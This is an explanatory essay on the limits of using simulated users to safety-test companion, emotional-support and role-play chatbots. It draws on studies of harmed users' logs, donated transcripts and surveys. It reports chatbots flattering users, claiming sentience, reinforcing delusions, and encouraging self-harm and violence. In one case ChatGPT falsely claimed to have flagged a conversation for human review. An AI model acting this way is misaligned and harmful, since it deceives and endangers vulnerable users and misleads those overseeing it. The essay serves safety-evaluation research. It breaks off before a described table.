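# Why emotional, companion and role-play conversations are hard to simulate when testing chatbots

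## Simulated users and the conversations they stand in for

User simulation tests a chatbot by having another language model write the user's messages. Researchers use it because some faults appear only over several exchanges, and conversations with volunteers are slow to gather and hard to reproduce. Many simulations involve practical tasks. In τ-Bench, one of the tests reviewed in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays an airline or retail customer while the chatbot tries to follow company policy. Researchers have since applied the method to more sensitive subjects. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) lists open-source tools that simulate users and then grade the chatbot's replies for emotional intelligence, encouragement of delusions or handling of suicide risk.

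A customer who wants to change a ticket has a goal that can be stated in one sentence. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company may have no goal, and it is much less clear that a language model can simulate that person well enough for the test to be informative.

### The test loop

A test starts with a persona card, which describes who the simulated user is, what it feels and how it writes, and a scenario, which describes the occasion and what the user wants out of it. The simulated user, itself a language model, uses both to write an opening message. The chatbot being tested, called the target model, replies. The simulated user then receives the whole conversation so far and writes its next message, and the exchange continues until it reaches a set length or the simulated user ends it. A judge, usually a third language model but sometimes a person, reads the transcript and scores it against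 a list of criteria. Repeating this with hundreds of persona cards gives an unsafe rate, which is the share of conversations in which the judge finds the harmful behavior.

Simulation setups vary a good deal. Liu and colleagues took their scenarios from real conversations, reducing each to a task such as writing a résumé for an accounts assistant. Some of their simulated users were described only as "a human user", while others had a description fitted to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The chatbot being tested was GPT-4o-mini with no special instructions, and GPT-5 did much of the labeling.

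In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its chatbot encourages lonely people to depend on it. The persona card describes Marian, a widow of 61 who sleeps badly, types short sentences without capitals and has not told her daughter how bad the evenings are. The scenario has her come for a recipe at half past eleven, and she will not ask for help outright. The simulated user opens with "how do i make leek soup for one", and the target model gives quantities. The next message is "he always made it. i still get out two bowls". The target model offers sympathy and asks about him. A few messages later the simulated user writes "you're easier to talk to than my daughter tbh". If the target model answers that it will always be there and Marian need not burden anyone else, the judge records a failure, because its criteria count discouraging human contact as one. If the target model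 answers that it is glad to listen and asks what makes the daughter hard to talk to, the conversation passes.

The score depends on the simulated user's messages as much as on the target model's replies. If Marian had announced at the outset that she was grieving, isolated and worried about depending on a chatbot, she would have given the model most of the answer. Liu and colleagues found that, even in ordinary tasks, simulated users are "easier interlocutors" who disclose more than real people do.

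### Four kinds of user

Four overlapping kinds of user are the hardest to simulate. Intimate users tell a chatbot things they don't tell other people. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 39% of the people who used AI for social or emotional purposes had told it things they would not tell anyone else. Distressed users talk to a chatbot about acute problems such as grief, panic or suicidal thoughts. One respondent to the same survey described AI as "a place where I can vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment" but felt no relationship with it, so users can confide their distress without being attached to the chatbot.

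The parasocially attached user feels that they have a relationship with the chatbot, though it cannot reciprocate as a person would. Such a user may still understand what the chatbot is. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, describes people who found comfort in confiding in a chatbot while knowing that it was artificial. The chatbot is usually a friend or romantic partner. These roles accounted for 36% and 31% of the 8,207 Reddit interactions classified in *Frictionless Love* (2026). The fiction-immersed user writes a story with the chatbot in which each voices a character, and the user's character may or may not say what the user means.

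One person can be all of these in an evening. Marian asks about soup, turns out to be grieving, grows fond of the chatbot, and might well go on to ask it to answer as her husband would have. Something like this happens in real use. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that in longer conversations counseling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship the person had not come for, as Axios reported in *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). In the ChatGPT logs behind *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), when people treated ChatGPT as a companion, they often talked about their mental health. Role-play can also turn into something else. In one of the 19 sets of logs that Moore and colleagues collected from harmed users, sexual role-play led into exchanges in which the chatbot credited the user with building it a consciousness.

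These shifts matter to a tester because chatbots respond differently to each state. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) sorts individual user messages into small talk, distress and help-seeking, and compares three products. When users disclosed distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to offer practical support than two companion apps, Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) and Replika (by 30). When users asked for help outright, the three did not differ significantly. Testing with simulated users who always ask for help would therefore hide the difference in how the products respond to distress.

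### How common such conversations are

The figures companies report are small, and each measures something different. In 2025 Anthropic put "affective" conversations at 2.9% of Claude use, counting interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship and sexual or romantic role-play. The nearest successor to that study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. The two figures don't show that the share doubled, because the newer category includes people asking what to do about a job or their savings and excludes those who only want company. Timing also affects the figures, since personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when emotional support is among the topics that grow (Anthropic Economic Index, June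 2026).

OpenAI's 2025 usage study classed 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The games and role-play category includes users who treat the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. OpenAI's current data, in *Signals individual data* (2026), also divide messages into asking, doing and expressing. Any of the four kinds of user can send more than one of these types of message. For example, Marian's recipe request is asking, and her remark about the two bowls is expressing. ChatGPT isn't typical of the whole market. *State of AI* (2026) examined more than 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that passed through OpenRouter, a service offering access to many models, and found that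 creative role-play was unexpectedly popular there.

Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed possibly heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the first figure represents 560,000 people, as the newsletter Platformer pointed out, and each of the others represents 1.2 million. By August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). If the rates had stayed the same, which nobody outside the company can check, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million expressing suicidal intent.

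Surveys give much larger percentages, partly because they count people, while the logs count messages or conversations. Someone who confides in a chatbot once a month and uses it for work every day counts fully in a survey, but the confiding is only a small fraction of what the logs record. The rest of the difference comes from definitions. The Elon survey, for which the polling firm YouGov screened 4,268 adults in May 2026, found that 27% of US adult internet users had used AI for social or emotional purposes, but using it for amusement alone was enough to count. Within that group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely, 17% had role-played situations they might face and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5%, 5% and 2% of adult internet users. These figures are close to those in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which found that 4% of US adults used chatbots for companionship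 and 10% for emotional support or advice.

The shares are higher among young people and people in distress, so those most at risk are over-represented in this kind of use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey could not establish which came first. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) covers a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had sought help with their mental health from it, rising to almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

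### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of simulated testing tend to treat three separate claims about emotional, companion and role-play conversations as one. The first is that serious failures are concentrated in these conversations. The second is that simulated users resemble real ones less closely in them than in other conversations. The third is that test suites contain too few of them.

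If all conversations are sorted into kinds, each kind has a share of real use, w, and a rate at which the chatbot fails real users, f. The chatbot's true failure rate is the sum of w × f over all kinds. A test suite instead measures the sum of v × g, where v is the kind's share of the suite and g is the failure rate with simulated users. The clustering claim is that f is unusually high for emotional, companion and role-play sessions. The coverage claim is that v is too low for them. Fidelity is how closely simulated users resemble real ones. If the resemblance is poor, there is no reason to expect g to match f.

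The classifier in Anthropic's guidance study found sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of truth or their interests, in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. A test suite that left out relationship conversations would report a rate of about 7%, even with perfect simulated users. This is some support for clustering, although sycophancy is a milder failure than encouraging self-harm and the figures depend on an automatic classifier.

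Each of these claims could be true without the others. Chatbots might fail mostly in companion conversations even if language models can play a lonely widow as convincingly as an airline customer, in which case more tests of the existing kind would be enough. Or language models might simulate grief badly while chatbots respond to real grief fairly well, and the tests would then mostly produce false alarms. Coverage could be thin simply because coding tasks are easier to score. Whether it counts as thin also depends on what it is compared with. A test suite that represented ChatGPT's weekly users in proportion would include only one or two people with heightened attachment per thousand simulated users, too few to study attachment.

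Writing more persona cards fixes thin coverage, but if the simulated users don't behave like real ones, more cards will only produce more unrealistic conversations.

### Resembling users and provoking failures

Testers also use simulated users either to estimate how often a chatbot fails or to provoke failures. For an estimate, the simulated users should behave like real ones, both individually and as a population. Whether many people write the way a simulated user does matters less when the aim is to provoke a failure, because the simulated user only needs to bring out any failure that exists.

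Anthropic's "stress-testing" is a clear case of provocation, though it uses recorded conversations instead of simulated users. Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, which it describes as measuring behavior "under deliberately adverse conditions". The results can show that one model holds up better than another, but not how often either would flatter an ordinary user, because Anthropic chose conversations that had already gone wrong.

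Even simulated conversations that closely resemble real ones are a poor way to find rare failures. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 perfectly lifelike conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. On a service with millions of conversations a day, the same failure would happen hundreds of times daily.

Simulated dialogues can produce the same test results as real ones without resembling them. Liu and colleagues distinguish concurrent validity, where a test with simulated users gives outcomes similar to those from real dialogues, from content validity, where the simulated dialogues themselves reflect real ones. They write that researchers often check only concurrent validity. A test suite can pass that check by accident, for instance when an overly compliant simulated user offsets an overly strict judge, and the results may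 no longer match with the next model.

A simulated user who never argues would miss much of the sycophancy problem, since in Anthropic's data the sycophancy rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not. But provocation can also test the wrong behavior. A simulated Marian who opened with a blunt statement of suicidal intent might only trigger the crisis response that developers have already trained for, and the test would never reach what the chatbot writes forty messages into a gentle conversation about soup.

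## Transcripts of real companion users and delusional conversations

Researchers need long transcripts to study what a chatbot writes forty messages into a gentle conversation, but few people share theirs. Most of the available transcripts come from people who believe a chatbot harmed them, from research volunteers, and from screenshots on Reddit. Chatbot companies hold far more, but usually only they can analyze them.

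### Nineteen users who reported harm

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some people answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences, or through journalists who had investigated their stories. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067, and two people's logs make up nearly half the total. Most of the chats whose model is known were with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

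The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, later cut to 28. A code is a yes-or-no label for a single message, such as whether the user expresses isolation or whether the chatbot claims to understand the user as nobody else does. Labeling every message by hand was not feasible, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and scored how well a code fit on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a match, except for the codes about harm and a few others, which required at least 9.

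To check Gemini's judgments, three people then judged each of 560 messages. Agreement between Gemini and the human majority was 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.61 on a related measure. That is respectable for judgments this subjective, but Gemini's rates are probably too high. Among the 280 messages drawn at random, it found a match 49 times and the human majority 25 times. Because suicidal and violent thoughts matter so much, two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for them. They kept 69 of 81 as suicidal and 82 of 133 as violent.

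Gemini labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's introduction, and in more than 70% according to a chart that gives each participant equal weight. Both figures sound worse than they are because summarizing what the user had just said counted as sycophancy. The chatbot did this in over a third of its messages, and counselors do it too. Its habit of attributing grand significance to users or their ideas is harder to excuse. It did so in 37.5% of its messages, telling one person that an insight was the kind that turns into a multibillion-dollar product.

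Every participant expressed romantic or friendly affection for the chatbot and treated it as sentient. After a user declared romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Allowing for how far along a conversation already was, Moore and colleagues estimated that it continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, and more than 1.5 times as long after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already likely to talk for longer may have been more likely to express it. Logs from 19 participants aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

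The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain after 66% of the suicidal messages, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10% of cases, or roughly seven messages. They encouraged violent thoughts more often, in a third of cases according to the paper's chart and introduction. The body of the text gives 17%, which is probably a slip, since the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. One of the 19 people, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

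This coding would have had trouble catching a failure that appears in one long transcript, where a chatbot misrepresented its own abilities. One of the 28 codes covers this, but Gemini's agreement with people on it was barely above chance, at 0.08. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) went through more than a million words that Allan Brooks exchanged with ChatGPT in 2025. Over nearly a month, the chatbot had built up his belief that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the matter, and a few hours later it said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do any of this.

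One case can't show how often this happens, and it may not be independent of the other 19, because Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for putting them in touch with participants. But it does suggest that testers should look at what happens after a delusion collapses. The false promises came then, when Brooks was lucid, distressed and asking a practical question. A simulated conversation that ends once the chatbot has endorsed or challenged the delusion would never reach that stage.

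### Donated and posted conversations from companion apps

Most of those 19 people used ChatGPT, a general assistant. For apps sold as companions, the fullest transcripts come from volunteers. *When Chatbots Accommodate* uses chats that Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang and colleagues had collected from Character.AI and Replika users. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 303 adult users of the same two apps, 167 of whom agreed to donate their conversations. The two papers very likely share data, because Hwang is an author of both and the second reuses an existing donated collection. The overlap may be partial, since one began with 553 transcripts and the other with 155, but it is safer not to treat them as independent samples. Both teams also removed role-play transcripts, so neither paper describes users immersed in fiction.

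Conversation lengths are extremely uneven. The 47 Replika transcripts in *When Chatbots Accommodate* average 564 turns, but the median is 30. A few very long conversations supply most of the 26,492 turns, so a test built around the average length would resemble almost no user's conversation. The Character.AI transcripts are less skewed, with a mean of 64 turns and a median of 32.

Replika mostly asked questions. When users were distressed about something in themselves rather than an outside event, it was 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to reply with a follow-up question. Character.AI was 11 points more likely to validate the feeling and 7 points more likely to agree with something the user believed. The Character.AI figures are averages across user-created characters whose instructions the researchers never saw, so they may be a poor guide to any one character. The figures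 may also understate how often the chatbots challenged users, because the language model that labeled the replies identified only about a third of those in which the chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere.

Nguyen and colleagues had three to five people label each of 114 transcripts for 14 behaviors that may indicate emotional overreliance. At least one behavior appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but only 9.8% of the users' messages showed any, and five transcripts contained 61% of those messages. The 63.2% includes a good deal of mild behavior. The most widespread of the 14 was treating the chatbot as somebody with experiences of its own, as when one user asked a chatbot about its life as a spy. Signs of harm from the relationship, such as distress or growing dependency, appeared in 10.5% of transcripts.

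Some failures in these chats would not appear on a typical list of safety problems. One person told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, and Replika asked for the user's name. The user angrily told it to "pretend [to be] human for once". A tester looking for encouragement of self-harm or delusion would score Replika's question as harmless, and a simulated user that patiently gave its name would hide the problem.

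Reddit offers far more material, but in shorter excerpts. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) began with 110,258 posts and 40,243 images, most of them screenshots of Replika conversations. It extracted 10,371 excerpts and posts involving harmful behavior, which made up 29.3% of its Replika interactions. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) collected 43,851 snippets of Replika conversations from 7,074 Reddit users and published 2,123 of them with labels for eight kinds of harm and for no harm. Nearly half of the published snippets are sexual.

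Neither collection shows how often harm occurs, because people post the conversations they find funny, touching or disturbing. AICompanionBench is even more selective, and includes only snippets that at least four of six language models flagged as unsafe. The snippets average seven messages, about what fits on a phone screen, so they can show a bad reply but rarely the conversation that led to it.

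AICompanionBench is more useful as a check on models that judge conversations. Ren and colleagues had 20 language models sort the snippets into the nine categories and compared the results with a human annotator's labels. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%. Even the better models had trouble recognizing manipulation, and they often called harmless exchanges unsafe. The annotator saw the models' answers before finalizing the labels, which probably raised the measured accuracy. A test of a companion chatbot can therefore be scored wrongly even when the conversation is real.

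### Whether failures cluster in these conversations

Collections of harmful conversations can't show that failures are concentrated in emotional and companion sessions, because they leave out harmless conversations. All 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied were affectionate toward the chatbot. If one in ten of all users is affectionate, harm is ten times as common among affectionate users as among users in general, but if nine in ten are, it is hardly more common. To find out which is true, researchers need a sample that wasn't selected for its outcomes.

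The largest such sample is 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had language models rate these conversations for "disempowerment potential", which means a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their values. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential for false beliefs, for example by confirming a persecution delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

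The combined rate of moderate and severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health or society and culture, and below 1% in software development. The rate also rose with how attached, dependent or vulnerable the user appeared to be. This is the best available evidence for clustering, but it has two weaknesses. First, people seldom ask a chatbot for moral judgments while debugging a program, so a measure that includes handing over such judgments will find more cases in personal conversations almost by definition. Second, the same model rated both the user's state and the chatbot's behavior from the same transcript, so its impression of one could have influenced its rating of the other.

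A small category with a high failure rate can still produce fewer failures than a large category with a low one. Software made up about 40% of the conversations, so a rate just under 1% would produce up to four problem conversations in every thousand overall. Relationship conversations would have to be 5% of all traffic to match that. Testers can use the rate to judge the risk to a particular user, but to reduce the total number of failures they also need to know how common each kind of conversation is.

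The sycophancy rates in Anthropic's guidance study avoid part of the definitional problem, because every conversation in the sample was about a personal decision, and a chatbot can flatter someone about a career plan as easily as about a marriage. The rate for relationship conversations was still nearly three times the overall rate. Pushback from users may be part of the reason. Sycophancy was twice as common, or nine percentage points higher, when users pushed back, which they did in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of others. But that six-point difference in pushback would raise the relationship rate by only about half a percentage point, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The one-sided accounts people give of their partners probably matter more, and instructing a simulated user to argue would not reproduce them.

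The rates can also change quickly. Anthropic turned the patterns it found into invented relationship scenarios and used them in training. In the company's stress test on recorded conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half as much sycophancy about relationships as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much the new training data contributed, because much else changed between the models. The drop at least suggests that invented conversations can be useful when they are based on patterns found in real ones.

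*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ChatGPT's responses depend more on the subject of a conversation than on who the user is. The researchers recruited 766 people who filled in a depression questionnaire and donated their chat histories. The 195 with at least moderate symptoms discussed mental health in 5.7% of their conversations, against 3.1% for everyone else, and were more often lonely, self-critical or looking for support. ChatGPT was no more sycophantic toward them overall. It did give them somewhat more uncritical agreement, but this difference did not hold up after the researchers adjusted for topic, model and other factors.

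ChatGPT also steered both groups toward professional help at nearly the same rate (16.9% and 16.0%), even though the more depressed users asked for support about twice as often. Sehgal and colleagues did not validate the labels, which came from GPT-4o-mini, so they could have missed small differences in either direction. Still, these results are compatible with the ones from Claude. The Claude study counted users as vulnerable if they seemed so in the conversation, whereas the questionnaire also identified people who did not reveal their depression to the chatbot, which therefore could not take it into account.

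There is fair evidence that general assistants' milder failures are more frequent in personal conversations. But the donated chats and Reddit screenshots can't show how common severe failures are on companion apps. Measuring that would require the traffic held by Replika and Character.AI.

### What a simulated user would have to reproduce

To test for failures that happen late in a conversation, a simulated user has to stay believable long enough to reach them. In the Claude data, conversations in the clusters where the chatbot confirmed stories of surveillance and persecution ran to roughly 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and the user's suspicions grew along the way. Many simulated tests stop sooner. But making every simulated conversation long would also be unrealistic, since half of the Replika transcripts had 30 turns or fewer. A realistic population of simulated users would consist mostly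 of people who soon leave, with a few who stay for thousands of messages, and those in each group would have to resemble the real users who leave or stay.

Those few users also return repeatedly. Among the 63 donors whose Character.AI and Replika histories had usable dates, the median history covered a couple of hours and two sessions, while the average was 92 days and 28 sessions. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) published ten people's complete conversations with one companion app, totalling 27,218 messages over periods of up to 120 days. One person wrote every day for 111 days, while another wrote on nine days out of 36. Sehgal and colleagues found that depressed ChatGPT users discussed mental health in more separate months than other users did, and did a larger share of their chatting between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

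The chatbot can also change over such periods. *When Chatbots Accommodate* includes an experiment in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks, with a memory that carried over between sessions. By the end, it was asking distressed users fewer follow-up questions. It also set boundaries or referred people elsewhere more often when their distress came from within. A single-session test would miss that drift because each conversation would start with no history.

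The people in RealCompanion rarely mentioned the past, even when they returned for months. In a random sample of their messages, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread, but the furthest message these relied on was typically more than 2,000 messages back. Behnam and colleagues point out that tests of a chatbot's memory tend to have the opposite pattern, because test writers build the conversation around the fact the chatbot is supposed to remember. A simulated Marian with "widow, misses husband's cooking" on her persona card would probably bring him up every evening, while a real one might mention the two bowls once, in March, and expect the chatbot to understand in June why she doesn't want a recipe for two.

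The same problem affects symptoms of depression. Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify depressed users from the language in their whole chat histories, and their best classifier scored 0.591 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Given one user with symptoms and one without, it would identify the right one about 59% of the time. If a judge can tell from ten messages that a simulated user is depressed, the simulation probably exaggerates the symptoms.

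Real users also receive messages they did nothing to prompt. In RealCompanion the companion wrote first on 217 of the 430 active days, the user on 207 and the app itself on six. An active day is one on which the user wrote something, so the count leaves out any days when the companion wrote and got no answer. In the standard test loop the simulated user always writes first, so the loop can't test a companion that opens by saying it missed the user, or a user who ignores that message. The data come from only ten users, and the app is unusual in having daily streaks, mini-games and virtual snacks, but safety tests ought to cover a companion that writes first on about half of active days.

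Those conversations also include a small, accidental trial of machine-written user messages. The app attached 32,688 suggested replies to 8,121 of the companion's messages, and users could send one with a tap. Of the 12,795 messages that users sent, 33 matched a suggestion exactly. These ten people almost always preferred to write something else, but people may ignore such buttons whatever is on them, so this is weak evidence about how well software can predict a user.

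A change of belief may be the hardest thing to imitate. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) went back to the logs of the 19 harmed users to find out whether the chatbots had influenced the delusions or merely echoed them. They started with a label for each message, marking whether it endorsed a delusion. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion affects the odds that later messages will too, and this effect fades with each turn. The logarithm of the odds that the next message will be delusional is a baseline plus what remains of the effects of earlier messages. The model has four kinds of effect, each with its own initial strength and its own half-life, the number of turns it takes to lose half its strength.

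| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns by the party influenced) |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages on the chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot's messages on its own later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User's messages on their own later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply but has almost no effect a few turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user starts much weaker but fades more slowly, and it is the larger of the two after about two turns. These effects add up when delusional messages come in quick succession, so the largest influence on average was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own next message, which roughly tripled the odds that it would be delusional. Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model without the chatbot's influence on the user,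 and it matched the logs far less well.

This does not prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Something outside the conversation, such as a week without sleep, could have influenced both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. The labeling may also have exaggerated the links between neighboring messages, because the language model that labeled each message also saw the three before it. A controlled experiment would settle the question, but it would expose people to a chatbot that reinforces their delusions, which Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical.

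If the model is even roughly right, a fixed persona card leaves out half of the process, the chatbot's effect on the user. A simulated user who is certain from the first message that the chatbot is conscious can test how it handles a settled delusion, but not whether it would have produced one. To test that, Marian would have to start out knowing that she is typing to software. By the third week, she would have to be able to doubt this because of what the software had written to her, but also be able to get bored and stop chatting.

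## Studies of people who role-play with chatbots

Role-play is probably harder to simulate than ordinary confiding like Marian's. A user who writes a story with a chatbot has to keep a character's beliefs and feelings consistent as well as their own, and the chatbot sees mostly what the character says and does. This also makes the chatbot's replies harder to judge, even when the user is real.

### Author and character

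Much of the research concerns Character.AI, where users write a description and a greeting for a character, which a language model then plays. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied the platform's official community on Discord, a chat service, in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*. They read 4,172 self-introductions, half of them by people who gave their age as 13 to 17, and 148 other posts by minors. Of the minors who introduced themselves, 59% had created a character. Many of these "characters" were stories with a whole cast. Users wrote dialogue in quotation marks and narration in italics, so a single message can contain two people's speech and an instruction about what happens next.

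The same person may also use the same characters for different purposes. One 14-year-old made characters for role-play, went to them at other times "to rant and vent", and sometimes "created chaos with them". A persona card that described this user as a role-player, or as a distressed teenager, would be accurate only some of the time.

Users also direct the chatbot from outside the story. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 22,374 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum. They describe users as both performers and directors. People ask for another version of a reply, rewrite it themselves, or take over the chatbot's character when the story stalls. One user wrote a plot summary every four messages because the chatbot kept forgetting to be unfriendly. Another recommended telling the chatbot to stop doing something,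 then deleting the request so the story still reads smoothly.

This editing can make a saved transcript misleading. If a chatbot turns a friendly scene sexual three times in ten and the user replaces the reply each time, the transcript contains none of these failures. If the user deletes a message correcting the chatbot, the chatbot appears to have changed course by itself. Rewritten replies also affect later ones, because the model treats them as its own earlier words and continues from there. In the standard test loop, a simulated user can only add messages, so the test misses these effects unless the tester also lets the simulated user edit and delete messages.

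Users also differ in how closely their characters resemble them. Some of the Reddit users play themselves with an added superpower, while others play a dragon or a ghost. A lesbian user enjoyed romances with male characters "because I'm not my character", whereas another user tried out male pronouns in role-play and realized that he was trans. Some people avoid their real names just to be able to deny the chat was theirs, so an invented name is poor evidence that the feelings are invented.

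### A character in despair

Suppose that Joel, who is 19, plays Tam, a radio operator alone at an Antarctic station, while the chatbot plays Captain Reyes, whose ship is coming to fetch him. After an hour of cheerful adventure, Joel writes that Tam has switched off the beacon. Tam's next line is "tell the ship to turn round. nobody would notice if this place went quiet". Joel may be setting up a dramatic rescue. He may be describing himself, having spoken to no one for a week. Or he may have started writing the rescue and realized halfway through the line that it was true of him.

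If Reyes sadly agrees to turn the ship round, the reply suits the first reading but is dangerous on the others. If the chatbot drops the story and gives a crisis line number, it may help Joel if he is in trouble, but it spoils his evening if he isn't. The chatbot could also have Reyes order Tam to switch the beacon back on and keep talking, and add a brief question to Joel outside the story. That seems reasonable on every reading, though a judge looking for a crisis referral might fail it.

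A tester can't judge the reply properly without knowing whether Joel had planned the scene, how much of Tam came from his own life, whether his characters usually end up like this, and how he felt before and afterwards. If Joel is simulated, the persona card can specify all this, but the chatbot can't see the card. A judge who sees it may blame the chatbot for missing something no reader could have known. A tester could avoid this by scoring the same reply twice, once assuming Joel is safe and once assuming he isn't.

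Real users sometimes get hurt by the stories they role-play. One Reddit user was playing a scene about infidelity when the character said "you just weren't enough for me", and the user realized that they were crying. A judge could easily accept that line as ordinary drama. Posts like this one can't show how often users get hurt. Ma and colleagues' model classified 19.8% of posts as emotional attachment, but that share is probably too high, because when they checked the model against human labels, it found emotional outcomes in 74 posts and people found them in 33.

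### The stories people choose

Many popular characters are meant to behave badly. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI characters and analyzed 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 picked at random. Of the popular descriptions, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, and about a quarter involved unequal power, typically with the character as a boss, celebrity or bully. Violence or abuse appeared in 22% of the popular descriptions and 12% of the random ones, and obsessive attachment appeared in 18% and 9%. Kieserman says in *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, an article from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, that the chatbots are more like fan fiction than a replacement for companionship.

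A judge with a checklist written for companion chatbots would count jealousy and threats as failures, although here the character's creator asked for them and the user may have picked the character for that reason. Excusing everything as part of the script would be just as wrong, because a frightening scene that is useful practice for one user can be an unpleasant surprise for another. In the 2,078 Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues also read, one user wanted a character to fall in love slowly and complained that it proposed after a single compliment. Another posted a chatbot's description of sexual coercion and warned others who find such scenes distressing. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common, partly because the platform's filters sometimes cut a reply off halfway. One person replayed situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, to practice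 handling them where nobody could get hurt.

This study covers what people asked for and what they said about it afterwards, but not the chats themselves. It therefore can't show how often a character described as violent became violent, or whether users then steered the chat elsewhere.

### Sixteen interviews and a two-week diary

Interviewers can ask users what they meant. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 adults in Australia who used role-play chatbots. One had repeatedly started sexual conversations with a character and had to be careful not to escalate them. Another complained that characters became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that". Even if both had received identical messages, only the second would have objected.

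The interviews also covered life outside the chat. One person had turned to a chatbot to vent, and the harsh character's replies stayed "in my head" and made the person blunter with other people. Another felt comforted during chats but bad afterwards, on realizing they would rather talk to the character than to people. Neither effect would appear in a transcript. But interviewees may misremember what they did or make it sound better, and Deng and colleagues excluded anyone with a serious current mental health condition, so the study left out the users whom safety tests most need to represent.

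For the second part of the study, 102 people who met the same conditions used the researchers' own platform, where GPT-4.1 played 500 popular characters. They chatted for about ten minutes a day for a week and then stopped for a week. Each day they chatted, they picked an emoji for their mood when they logged in, after five minutes and after ten. They also filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two. An algorithm sorted them into four groups by their initial scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety. The last column of the table gives the share of exchanges (a user message and its reply) that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged for harassment, hate, self-harm, sex or violence. Two researchers checked the flags.

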